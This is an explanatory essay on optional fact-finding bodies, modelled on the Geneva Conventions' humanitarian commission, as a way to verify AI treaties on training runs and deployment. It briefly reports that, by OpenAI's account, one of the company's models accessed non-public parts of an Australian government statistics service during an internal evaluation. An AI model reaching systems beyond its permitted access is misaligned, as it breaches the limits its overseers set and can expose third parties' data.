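# Optional fact-finding bodies for verifying compliance with AI agreements

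## What is an optional fact-finding body, and what would an AI agreement ask of it?

An optional fact-finding body is a standing institution that investigates alleged violations of an international agreement, but only between states that have chosen to accept it. It establishes what happened but cannot punish. The usual example is the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (the Commission), which states created under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions to investigate violations of the laws of war. Researchers have begun to draft international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence, and any such agreement would need verification, a way for each party to check whether the others are complying. An optional fact-finding body could do part of that work.

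Suppose two states, A and B, have promised to declare every large training run, the computation that produces an AI model. A's intelligence service notices that a data centre in B used a great deal of power for three months in which B declared no training runs. A accuses B of a secret run. B replies that the data centre was running existing models for customers, which also takes a great deal of power. Other governments cannot tell who is right. A may be mistaken, may have invented the charge, or may have good evidence that it will not share because doing so would expose a source. The accusation will remain unresolved unless someone both states can tolerate examines the records and the building.

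### Four different jobs

People use "verification" for at least four activities, and an institution that is good at one may be useless for another.

| Task | What sets it off | What it yields | In an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Nothing: it runs all the time | A record, with occasional anomalies | Meters on a data centre's power supply |
| Inspection | A schedule, a quota or a suspicion | A comparison of a site with what the state declared | Inspectors count the chips in a declared hall |
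| Fact-finding | An allegation about a particular event | A report on what happened | A panel examines whether an undeclared run took place last spring |
| Adjudication | A legal claim | A binding judgment | A court decides whether the run broke the agreement and what the state owes |

Nuclear safeguards show the difference between monitoring and inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear plants with cameras and seals, which its inspectors check on each visit to see whether anyone has moved material since the last one. A challenge inspection, which one party requests at short notice because it suspects another, resembles fact-finding because both start from a suspicion. But the inspectors mostly learn what is at a site on the day they arrive, while a fact-finding body tries to establish what happened in an alleged event and may need documents, witnesses and satellite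 images as much as a visit.

The distinction between fact-finding and adjudication is older. The Hague Convention of 1899 on the peaceful settlement of disputes gave international commissions of inquiry their first general rules and limited their reports to findings of fact. The states in dispute remained free to decide what to do with the findings. A court such as the International Court of Justice also establishes facts, but it then applies the law to them, and its judgment binds the parties.

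A fact-finding body does not detect secret AI training runs by itself. If no satellite, whistleblower or power meter gives a government grounds for suspicion, no one makes an allegation for the body to investigate, and the run continues. The body also cannot make a state stop. Another institution, or the other parties acting on their own, would have to provide the first clue and impose the consequences.

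### How a state gives its consent

An international body can investigate on a state's territory only if the state consents, and treaties provide for that consent in several ways.

In the most demanding arrangement, every state that joins the treaty must accept inspections. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 may request a challenge inspection of any other party, which has no right to refuse. A government that objects to this has to stay out of the convention.

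An opt-out is milder. A state that joins the 1984 Convention against Torture accepts that the treaty's expert committee may inquire into reports of systematic torture, unless the state declares otherwise when it joins. An optional protocol is a separate treaty that states may join or ignore. Parties to the convention's 2002 protocol let international visitors into their prisons and police cells, but convention members that stay out of the protocol are still bound by the ban on torture.

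A declaration of acceptance reverses the default. A state uses it to accept a body's competence for future cases in advance, and a state that says nothing has not accepted that competence. The Commission works this way, so a government may join the underlying treaty without accepting inquiries.

That leaves ad hoc consent, which covers only one case or conflict. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for torpedo boats. The incident brought Britain and Russia close to war, but they agreed to have a commission of admirals from five countries investigate. Most of the commissioners concluded that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation.

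The Dogger Bank inquiry is encouraging, but its timing should worry designers of AI agreements. Both governments consented after the event, when each already knew a good deal about what an inquiry might find. A government that has hidden a training run will also know what an inquiry might find, and will probably refuse. Standing acceptance is meant to avoid this by having each state decide early, before it knows whether it will be accuser or accused. But a government that expects to cheat, or merely expects others to accuse it, can withhold its acceptance from the start.

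### Training runs, FLOP and deployment

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step while it processes text, images or other data. This computation is called a training run, as is any later computation that trains the same model further. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computing went into the model.

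Engineers estimate the total for a language model by a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 70 billion parameters that processes 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To turn such figures into hardware, take a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, which went into data centres in large numbers from 2023. Ten thousand of them need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A run on that scale occupies a building and a power line for weeks, which is the main reason why anyone thinks outsiders could verify a limit on training.

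A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a training run must be declared, inspected or avoided. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the developer to notify the EU authorities. People care about the finished model's abilities, and the threshold is only a rough stand-in for them, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing.

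Deployment means putting a trained model to use, either publicly or within the developer's own company, for instance to write its software. A model can also cause harm before it is deployed in either way. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, one of the company's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. An agreement that covered only products on sale would have missed the episode, and one that covered "deployment" might have missed it too, depending on how the drafters treated tests.

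Two of the promises an AI agreement could contain matter most here. The training commitment is a promise not to train a model above a compute threshold without declaring the run. The deployment commitment is a promise not to deploy a model without agreed safeguards, such as tests for dangerous abilities or controls on who may use it.

An investigator would face different problems under the two commitments. For the training commitment, the body would have to establish that a run took place, that its total passed the threshold, that the accused state was responsible for it, and that the state had not declared it. These facts all concern a finished event, and the central one is a quantity. For the deployment commitment, the body would have to identify the model, find out who was using it and when, and determine whether the safeguards were working at that time. A developer can switch a safeguard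 off and back on within hours, so a visit a month later may show very little.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent would matter most, have an incident channel on paper and a dialogue about risks, but no agreement on training or deployment that anyone could verify.

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes this mainly to staffing, since generalist diplomats and security officials ran the talks without the support of an institution that had both technical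 capacity and authority over the most advanced models.

Talks resumed in 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system through which it and China would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he gave no details of how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). President Trump and President Xi then met in Washington. Afterwards, both sides said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, and they scheduled an AI dialogue for November (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). There was no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*).

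Nothing public suggests that anyone could use the channel to investigate a breach. Bessent has described it as a way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes noted that, as of mid-November, the two governments had not made public who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks that contact points and agreed procedures could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. That would be valuable, and it is the closest the arrangement comes to fact-finding, but the facts would come from the government with the most reason to slant them. Contact can also fail, as it did in 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts by telephone after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

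Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI), so an investigator would have no text to apply. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi called more generally for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans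 in charge of military AI* noted, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major. Nor does either government appear to have reported a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The leaders will next meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Few observers expect a treaty soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and in Shenzhen Trump repeated his opposition to what he calls globalist regulation. The Asia Society analysis predicts a slower build-up of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, in areas such as cybersecurity, over at least one to two years. If that is right, an inquiry body that each state can choose whether to accept seems easier to agree on than compulsory inspection, although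 even an optional body needs a written commitment against which to check compliance.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, creates no promises between states, because Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" put in place four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a commentator whose team negotiated security agreements for the US committee on foreign investment writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken them. The accord uses the firm word "will" only at the end, where the companies undertake to meet regularly about standards. Auditors may examine a company under the accord, but it gives no foreign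 government or international body a right to ask questions. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin add, in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, that the accord does not require companies to inform regulators of safety problems, and that the "Super Intelligence Force" Trump has set up to work on incident reporting is not a regulator.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its parties report periodically to a conference of the parties, set up their own domestic oversight, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention does not provide for an international inquiry into an alleged breach. It also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and a dispute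 over a secret training run would probably arise in these areas. China took no part in the negotiations. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025, consists of 40 experts who assess published research and report once a year. The Assembly asked them for summaries that are relevant to policy without prescribing it, limited their work to non-military matters, and gave them no mandate to investigate states or companies.

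No AI agreement has ever had an optional inquiry commission, so the case for or against one has to rest on experience from elsewhere, chiefly the laws of war, arms control and international courts. The comparison is imperfect because warships, missiles and prisons usually belong to the state that consents to the inquiry, while the logs of a training run usually belong to a company. Lee and Hedlin point out in Delo that no US federal law obliges AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and that many of China's best technical experts work in research institutes with no power to demand a company's internal logs. A government could accept an inquiry in good faith and still have no legal means of producing the records.

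## How does the Geneva Conventions' fact-finding commission work, and what has it found?

The Commission is the only standing fact-finding body devoted solely to the laws of war. Article 90 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which established it, was a compromise between governments that wanted compulsory inquiries and governments that saw them as an intolerable intrusion on sovereignty. Braverman (2026), in *Fact-Finding in International Law*, explains that the drafters let each state accept inquiries in advance or decide case by case. She adds that many of the Commission's own members think the drafters made the conditions strict to ensure that it never began work. It has carried out only two investigations since 1991, and neither started in the way Article 90 envisages.

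### Article 90 step by step

The Commission could not be established until twenty parties to the protocol had accepted its competence, which took more than a decade. It was established in 1991 and adopted its rules of procedure in July 1992. Every five years Switzerland, which keeps the official record of who has joined the protocol, convenes the accepting states to elect fifteen members by secret ballot. Each of those states may nominate one person. Members serve in a personal capacity and have included judges, doctors, diplomats and senior military experts. Only accepting states can vote, which gives a government that expects to deal with the Commission a small reason to accept.

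A state can accept the Commission's competence with a one-sentence declaration. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, offers a model text in *The International Humanitarian Fact-finding Commission*. The state recognises the Commission's competence "ipso facto and without special agreement", meaning automatically and with no negotiation over each case, but only "in relation to any other High Contracting Party accepting the same obligation". A High Contracting Party is a state that has joined the protocol. Acceptance is therefore reciprocal, so a state that has not accepted cannot use another state's declaration against it. Braverman thinks such a state can, but this is hard to reconcile with the wording.

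Once two states have accepted the Commission's competence, either may request an inquiry into the other's conduct. A third accepting state that is not part of the conflict may also request one, according to the ICRC factsheet *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*. Norway, which has accepted, could therefore request an inquiry into a war between two other accepting states. Individuals and aid organisations cannot request inquiries, and the Commission cannot open one by itself. Where the declarations do not cover a case, a party to the conflict may still make a request, but the Commission must then put the allegation to the accused state and can investigate only if that state consents.

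The allegation has to concern a grave breach or another serious violation. "Grave breach" is the treaty's term for the worst violations, such as deliberate attacks on civilians. Article 90 was written for wars between states, but the Commission has long said that it would also look into civil wars if the parties agreed. Frits Kalshoven, the Commission's president from 1997 to 2001, reports in *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* that no government has objected.

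Unless the parties agree otherwise, a chamber of seven people conducts the inquiry. The Commission's president appoints five Commission members, after consulting the parties and with regard to regional balance, and each side appoints one more person for that case. None of the seven may be a national of a party to the conflict. The president also sets a deadline for the sides' appointments and, if a side misses it, fills the seat with another Commission member. Without this rule, an accused state could block an inquiry indefinitely by leaving its seat empty. Drafters of an AI agreement could copy the rule almost word for word.

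The chamber invites the parties to assist it and present evidence. It may also seek other evidence and investigate on site. Article 90 gives it no power to force entry or compel witnesses, so even after a state has accepted, much depends on whether its officials cooperate. The chamber shares all the evidence with the parties, who may comment on it and challenge it. This protects the accused, but in a dispute over a secret training run, an accuser could not show the chamber its evidence without also showing the accused state, which could expose the accuser's intelligence sources.

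At the end of an inquiry, the Commission sends the parties a report with the chamber's findings of fact and any recommendations. If the chamber could not gather enough evidence for impartial findings, the Commission must explain why. It cannot publish the findings unless all the parties to the conflict ask it to, so the accused state can keep them secret by not asking.

The accepting states pay the Commission's running costs, with help from voluntary contributions. The party that requests an inquiry advances the money for it, and the accused party later reimburses up to half. An accuser therefore bears at least half the cost even if the chamber confirms every allegation. If the accused makes counter-allegations, each side advances half. The parties can agree on other terms, according to the ICRC factsheet.

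The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work, differs from the treaty text on three points. It says that all seven chamber members come from the Commission and that the Commission may publish when the accused state has done nothing to end the violations, and it omits the fifty per cent limit on reimbursement.

### Who has accepted

The Practical Guide counts 76 accepting states, both in April 2023 and in 2025. Some sources give 77, which was probably right between Palestine's acceptance in 2018 and Russia's withdrawal of its acceptance in 2019. The ICRC law blog article *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2018) gives 76 for January 2018, before Palestine accepted.

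Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom now accepts the Commission's competence. China, France and the United States never have, and the United States has not ratified the protocol. China and the United States are the two governments that matter most for an AI agreement. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which all play important roles in making AI chips or the machines that produce them, do accept the Commission's competence. If acceptance of an AI commission followed the same pattern, the commission could examine some of the chip supply chain, but not the countries where the most capable models are trained.

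### Offers that governments declined or ignored

No state has ever used the declarations to start an inquiry into another state's conduct. Since 2015 the Commission has instead written to governments after serious incidents and offered its services. The Practical Guide gives this record of its offers to warring parties:

| Event | Offer to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US airstrikes on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, October 2015 | United States and Afghanistan | United States declined |
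| Attacks on hospitals and schools in northern Syria, February 2016 | Syria | Not accepted |
| Naval clash in the Kerch Strait, November 2018 | Russia and Ukraine | Both refused |
| Fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh, October 2020 | Armenia and Azerbaijan | No reply |
| War in Tigray, December 2020 | Ethiopia | No reply |
| War in Yemen, June 2021 | Yemen | No reply |
| Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, March 2022 | Russia and Ukraine | No reply |
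| War in Gaza, November 2023 | Israel and Palestine | No inquiry followed |

The hospital in Kunduz belonged to Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that publicly called for an independent investigation. The United States acknowledged responsibility but refused the Commission's offer and had its own military investigate, then declassified part of the result. So a government may accept blame for an event and still not let outsiders establish how it happened.

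The Kerch Strait case casts more doubt on the hope that standing acceptance will solve the problem of consent. In November 2018 Russian vessels fired on three Ukrainian naval ships near Crimea and captured them. This was the only conflict in the table in which both states had declarations in force, since Russia did not withdraw its own until almost a year later. Ukraine could therefore have requested an inquiry without Russia's permission, provided the clash amounted to a serious violation of the Geneva Conventions, which Russia would have disputed. Ukraine made no request and turned down the Commission's offer. It went instead to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ordered Russia in May 2019 to release the ships and their crews.

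Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo have also both accepted the Commission's authority. Congo has for years accused Rwanda of sending troops to fight on Congolese territory and has taken its complaints to international courts, but has never asked the Commission to investigate.

### The mine near Pryshyb, 2017

The Commission carried out its first investigation at the request of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an international organisation to which both Russia and Ukraine belong. In 2017 the OSCE had civilian monitors in eastern Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces were fighting Russian-backed armed groups. On 23 April an explosion badly damaged one of the monitors' armoured vehicles during a routine patrol near Pryshyb, a village in Luhansk province that the armed groups controlled. A paramedic died, and the other two people aboard were injured. Ukraine's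 security service opened a criminal case, and the prosecutor's office treated the explosion as terrorism.

On 18 May the OSCE's secretary general, Lamberto Zannier, signed an agreement with the Commission's president. The Commission agreed to establish the facts by conducting a forensic and technical examination of the blast scene, in light of the laws of war. Its mandate did not cover criminal responsibility. Alfredo Labbé, a Chilean ambassador and a vice-president of the Commission, led the team and chose its members from the Commission's proposals, in consultation with Zannier. No government appointed any of the members, whereas under Article 90 each side would have made an appointment.

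The team read documents and interviewed witnesses. It inspected the site, the vehicle and material collected on the ground, and had specialists analyse the injuries. Some evidence had disappeared by the time the team arrived, several weeks after the explosion, but it concluded with reasonable probability that the vehicle had hit a Russian-made anti-tank mine, a TM-62M with a pressure fuse. The mine lay on a slight curve in the track, where a vehicle's front and rear wheels probably follow different paths. Somebody had most likely laid it a day or two before the explosion. It could have been there for several days while other vehicles narrowly missed it, but it was unlikely to have been there for months, because hundreds of heavy vehicles would have passed over the spot.

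The team did not think anyone had meant to kill the monitors, who seldom used that track and had decided on the patrol at the last minute. Traffic on the road also left little opportunity to lay a mine just ahead of them. The team nevertheless concluded that any recent laying of anti-vehicle mines there violated the laws of war, because civilians were known to use the road and such mines can be set off by civilian and military vehicles alike.

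The published findings do not identify who laid the mine. The type of mine is not enough to tell, because armies across the former Soviet Union hold mines like it. The team therefore established a violation without attributing it to anyone. This was within its mandate, but it would be a serious gap in an agreement between states, where the other parties need to know whom to hold to account.

The OSCE published an executive summary on 7 September 2017, but the full report went only to its secretary general and its Permanent Council. The Practical Guide wrongly describes the full report as public. Every OSCE member state sits on the council, so Russia and Ukraine presumably both received the full text.

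Braverman regards the investigation as a success. She argues that it allowed the OSCE to keep working in Ukraine by showing that nobody had targeted the monitors, and that it made private talks about the use of mines possible. However, she had access only to the summary and offers little direct evidence for either effect. Her comparison with the UN's human rights monitors, who were in Ukraine at the same time, is more persuasive. They mentioned the explosion in a few lines of a long periodic report and drew no legal conclusion, whereas the Commission's team had the time and forensic skill to examine one event closely.

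### The aid convoy in Gaza, 2024

On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones fired in succession on three marked vehicles of World Central Kitchen, which was delivering food aid in Gaza. They killed seven people, among them Damian Soból, a Polish volunteer. Within a week the Commission had offered its help to the governments whose citizens had died, which Braverman lists as Australia, Canada, Palestine, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Poland accepted on 11 April, and no inquiry followed for any of the others.

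Poland was unusually supportive of the Commission. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Report* on Poland's pledge of support records that Poland belongs to a group of states that supports the Commission at the UN, and that a Polish professor has served as the Commission's first vice-president. On 20 June, Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski and the Commission's president, Thilo Marauhn, signed an agreement for the Commission to establish the circumstances of the attack. The Polish Foreign Ministry announced the agreement in *Memorandum of Understanding between Polish Government and International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2024), expressing hope that the work would help explain the incident quickly and fairly.

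The Commission delivered a confidential report on 18 October 2024, only four months after the signing. A short notice from the Polish government, *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025), made this date public the following July but gave no findings.

In October 2025 the report was still classified. The foreign ministry refused to release the findings or the government's position on them, citing diplomatic secrecy, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland says Israel not cooperating in probe of Polish volunteer's death* (2025). Deputy Foreign Minister Władysław Teofil Bartoszewski said that Poland could not establish more than it already had and was getting "no support from the Israeli side". A separate criminal investigation, which Polish prosecutors had been running since April 2024, had also stalled because neither Israel nor the United States had answered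 their requests for evidence and legal assistance. It is not publicly known whether Israel gave the Commission anything. Israel has never accepted the Commission's competence and did not sign the agreement with Poland.

On 19 August 2026 the Israeli military announced that it had closed its own case without a criminal investigation. The military said that its troops had seen a gunman on one of the convoy's trucks, that World Central Kitchen had hired armed guards without telling it, and that the convoy had left the agreed route (Notes from Poland, 2026). It also conceded that its troops had wrongly identified several people as armed. Two officers had lost their posts after the attack, and three others had received reprimands. World Central Kitchen (2026) rejected the military's account, and maintained that the military had known the team was unarmed and had a clear view of its marked vehicles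 throughout the strikes.

Poland summoned Israel's ambassador. In its *MFA statement* (2026), the Polish Foreign Ministry asked for the materials that Polish prosecutors had requested and for compensation for the families. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly called the decision "shameful". The public dispute was over facts, such as whether there had been a gunman and what the drone operators could see. The Commission's experts had reported on the same attack almost two years earlier, but the Polish statement cited the prosecutors' investigation and did not mention the Commission's report, which Poland does not appear to have published since.

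The report may have been inconclusive because it lacked Israeli evidence, or Poland may have used it privately. Outsiders cannot tell, which limits what the inquiry can contribute to a dispute among several governments. The OSCE released a summary in 2017 and Poland released nothing in 2024, and in both cases whoever commissioned the inquiry decided what to release. An AI agreement would have to settle beforehand at least which findings the other parties are entitled to see.

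### Why governments have left the Commission idle

Governments seldom explain why they have not asked for an inquiry, so most of the explanations come from lawyers and the Commission's supporters. The first reason in the 2018 ICRC article is a lack of political will, since states do not want certain facts exposed. The consent rules let them refuse, and most of the refusals in the table came from states that had never accepted the Commission's competence. But missing consent cannot explain why Ukraine did not invoke the declarations in 2018, or why Congo has not invoked them against Rwanda.

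Fear of counter-claims is a plausible reason in those cases. Under reciprocity, the accused state has the same right to request an inquiry as its accuser, and few armies at war are confident that an inquiry would find no violations in their own conduct. The drafters plainly expected counter-claims, because they wrote a rule for sharing the costs when both sides make allegations. The fear would probably be weaker in peacetime, but it would still exist under an AI agreement. A government that accused a rival of hiding a training run would have to be ready to face the same questions about its own data centres.

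Braverman argues that parties are more willing to hand over information if they are certain that the final report will stay secret, and in military matters she is surely right. But secrecy also removes much of a government's reason to make an accusation. Accusers usually want to convince other governments, and under Article 90 the accused can prevent those governments from ever reading the findings.

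Such a government can get more from rival bodies such as the UN Human Rights Council, which can set up a commission of inquiry without the accused state's consent and whose commissions publish their findings. The ICRC article points out that a state that already has to deal with one of these commissions has less reason to start a second, confidential inquiry. The article also mentions that few people know the Commission exists. It belongs to neither the UN nor the Red Cross movement, so it has no large organisation to support its work or promote it.

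Cost seems the weakest of the explanations. A country whose complaint succeeds still pays half of the bill, unless the parties agree to split it differently, and that might be enough to deter a small country. But the expenses of a seven-person chamber are trivial for most governments at war.

Governments have also declined to strengthen the system. At an international conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent in December 2015, they failed to agree on a proposal from Switzerland and the ICRC for a new mechanism to improve compliance with the laws of war. The proposal failed again at the next conference, in December 2019, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Supporters of the Commission also tried to have the 2019 conference's final text call on states to recognise its competence, but some states objected and the call was dropped. The Commission was left with a pledge of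 support from 31 states and national committees on humanitarian law. The Practical Guide interprets this as large opposition among states to permanent fact-finding bodies. That may overstate the opposition, since these conferences try to decide by consensus and a few determined governments can block a text. A few governments could block provisions in the same way if an AI agreement were negotiated by consensus.

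### The defence: good offices

The Commission's supporters reply that formal inquiries are only half of its job. Article 90 also gives it the task of using its good offices (a third party's help in settling a dispute or getting the parties to talk) to restore warring parties' respect for the Geneva Conventions and the protocol. On this view, the Commission can be useful even if no one invokes a declaration. ICRC's *Fact-finding in the age of distrust* (2026) argues that it could play a vital role at a time when warring parties dispute even basic facts.

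The Commission had a legal reason for classing both of its investigations as good offices. Neither met the conditions for a formal inquiry by ad hoc consent, because neither the OSCE nor Poland was a party to the conflict concerned and not all the warring parties had consented. Braverman calls the classification a clever workaround and says the Commission might defend it by arguing that the consent rules apply only to inquiries. The paragraphs on declarations and consent use the verb "enquire", as does the paragraph on investigating alleged violations, but the paragraph on good offices uses "facilitate".

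Braverman acknowledges substantial objections to this reading. The Commission's own rules of procedure treat good offices as a step that may follow an inquiry, which suggests that the same conditions govern both. Françoise Krill, a legal adviser at the ICRC, wrote in 1991 that the Commission could not restore respect for the law without first assessing the facts. And governments that insisted on strict consent in the 1970s can hardly have intended good offices to let the Commission investigate without it. In support of the reading, the UN General Assembly has mentioned the two functions separately in its resolutions for more than twenty years, and since 2018 it has welcomed the Commission's first mission. The ICRC's 2018 article favors ad hoc consent as the legal basis for the 2017 case, on the assumption that Ukraine must have agreed in some form to an investigation on its territory.

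Braverman believes that the Commission can safely continue, because only an unlikely step such as a General Assembly resolution or a renegotiation of the protocol could overturn its interpretation. She may well be right about the law, but a commission that starts work at a third party's request still needs access to the site and the accused state's cooperation to see that state's records. In 2017 the team inspected a crater in territory that armed groups held, so whoever controlled the road must have let it through. In the Gaza case, Israel held the best evidence of what the soldiers saw and decided, such as drone footage and radio traffic, and Poland had no way to obtain it.

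## How do acceptance and reciprocity decide what can be examined?

An optional body has standing authority over a dispute only if both states have made a standing declaration accepting it. Even if almost half of a treaty's parties have done so, the body may lack that authority over four fifths of the possible disputes between pairs of parties.

### Counting pairs

If n of a treaty's N parties accept, the body can examine disputes between n(n−1)/2 of the N(N−1)/2 pairs of states, so the share of pairs it covers is roughly the square of the share of states that accept. Additional Protocol I has 174 parties, according to a 2024 report by the United Nations secretary-general, and 76 of them (44 per cent) have accepted the Commission. The Commission can therefore examine disputes between 2,850 of the 15,051 pairs, or 19 per cent. To cover half of the pairs, it would need 124 accepting states,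 48 more than it has now. When Russia withdrew its declaration in 2019, 76 others remained in force, so the Commission could no longer examine disputes between Russia and those 76 states.

An accepting state may also request an inquiry into a conflict between two other accepting states. Each open pair therefore has 74 outsiders who could make the accusation, which may help when the victim is afraid to. This right does not increase the number of open pairs.

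Counting pairs of states is better than counting individual states, but it still gives a dispute between Monaco and Mongolia as much weight as one between Russia and Ukraine. For an AI agreement, each pair's weight should depend on the two states' computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the United States' share of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 at 72 per cent, China's at about 10 per cent (including the chips China makes itself) and the rest of the world's at about 18 per cent.

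If every state with large computing capacity except China accepted an AI commission, about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power would be in accepting states. Yet the United States could not start an inquiry into a suspected Chinese training run, nor China into an American one, without the other's ad hoc consent.

A crude correction is to weight each pair by the product of the two states' shares of computing power. The US-China pair then has a weight of 72 × 10 = 720, a little under a third of the total for all pairs. China's refusal also closes its pairs with every other state, which removes about 40 per cent of the weighted coverage even though China has only a tenth of the computing power. If the United States also stayed out, as both countries have done with the Commission, less than 7 per cent of the weighted coverage would remain.

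China's share varies with how it is measured. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. An Epoch AI count of large AI chip clusters in May 2025 put China's share at 15 per cent. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch's customs data, gives China 18 per cent of the chips by number, many of them less powerful than American ones. On any of these figures, formal coverage would look high without China, but the most important pair of states, the United States and China, would be closed to examination.

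The agreement would also have to say whether a state's acceptance covers computers on its territory, computers that its companies own, or both. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and they run data centres in many countries. The users may be somewhere else again. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because customers can reach many of these machines remotely. If a Chinese company trained a model on chips it rented in Malaysia, and Malaysia and the United States had both accepted, an inquiry could examine the building and the rental records, but the customer's own files would be in China.

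### Why a government would accept

A game with two states, A and B, shows the effect of reciprocity. Each state chooses whether to accept. A state gains b if the body can examine the other state, and loses c if it can be examined itself.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. If Beijing holds back its developers while believing that American laboratories are secretly continuing, it has a strong reason to stop holding them back. The gain b therefore includes being able to keep one's own promise without worrying that the other side is cheating. The cost c includes the military and commercial secrets that investigators might learn and the embarrassment of anything they find.

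The table shows A's payoff under three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Both accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Neither accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reciprocity, b = 3, c = 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Reciprocity, b = 3, c = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reciprocity, b = 1, c = 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without reciprocity, declining is A's dominant strategy, meaning that A does better by declining whether B accepts or declines. If B accepts, A gets 3 by declining and 1 by accepting. If B declines, A gets 0 by declining and −2 by accepting. The same is true for B, so both decline and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had accepted.

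Under reciprocity, A can no longer examine B while staying closed itself, so the temptation to decline is gone, as is the danger of accepting alone. A gets 1 if both accept and 0 otherwise, so accepting is never worse than declining and is sometimes better. This is called weak dominance, and it holds whenever b is greater than c.

In the last row, A is ahead and has more to hide than to learn. It loses 1 if both accept, so it declines, and its refusal rules out inquiries between the two even if B wants them. B could offer something in return, such as a trade concession, but if B's own values are still 3 and 2, its entire gain of 1 would only just cover A's loss. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in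 advance. He thinks both might want it if neither expects a small lead to last. But if a large enough lead could become permanent, advance warning would weaken it, and the leader would have no incentive to take part.

It is unclear which government is the leader in this sense. The United States has far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But the United States might gain more from an inquiry than China would, because journalists, courts and Congress already expose a good deal about American companies.

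China has reason to fear investigators even if it keeps its promises about training, because many of its chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s through 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of China's total computing power. An investigator counting the chips in a Chinese data centre might find some of them, and Beijing would have to assume that Washington would use the discovery to tighten its export controls.

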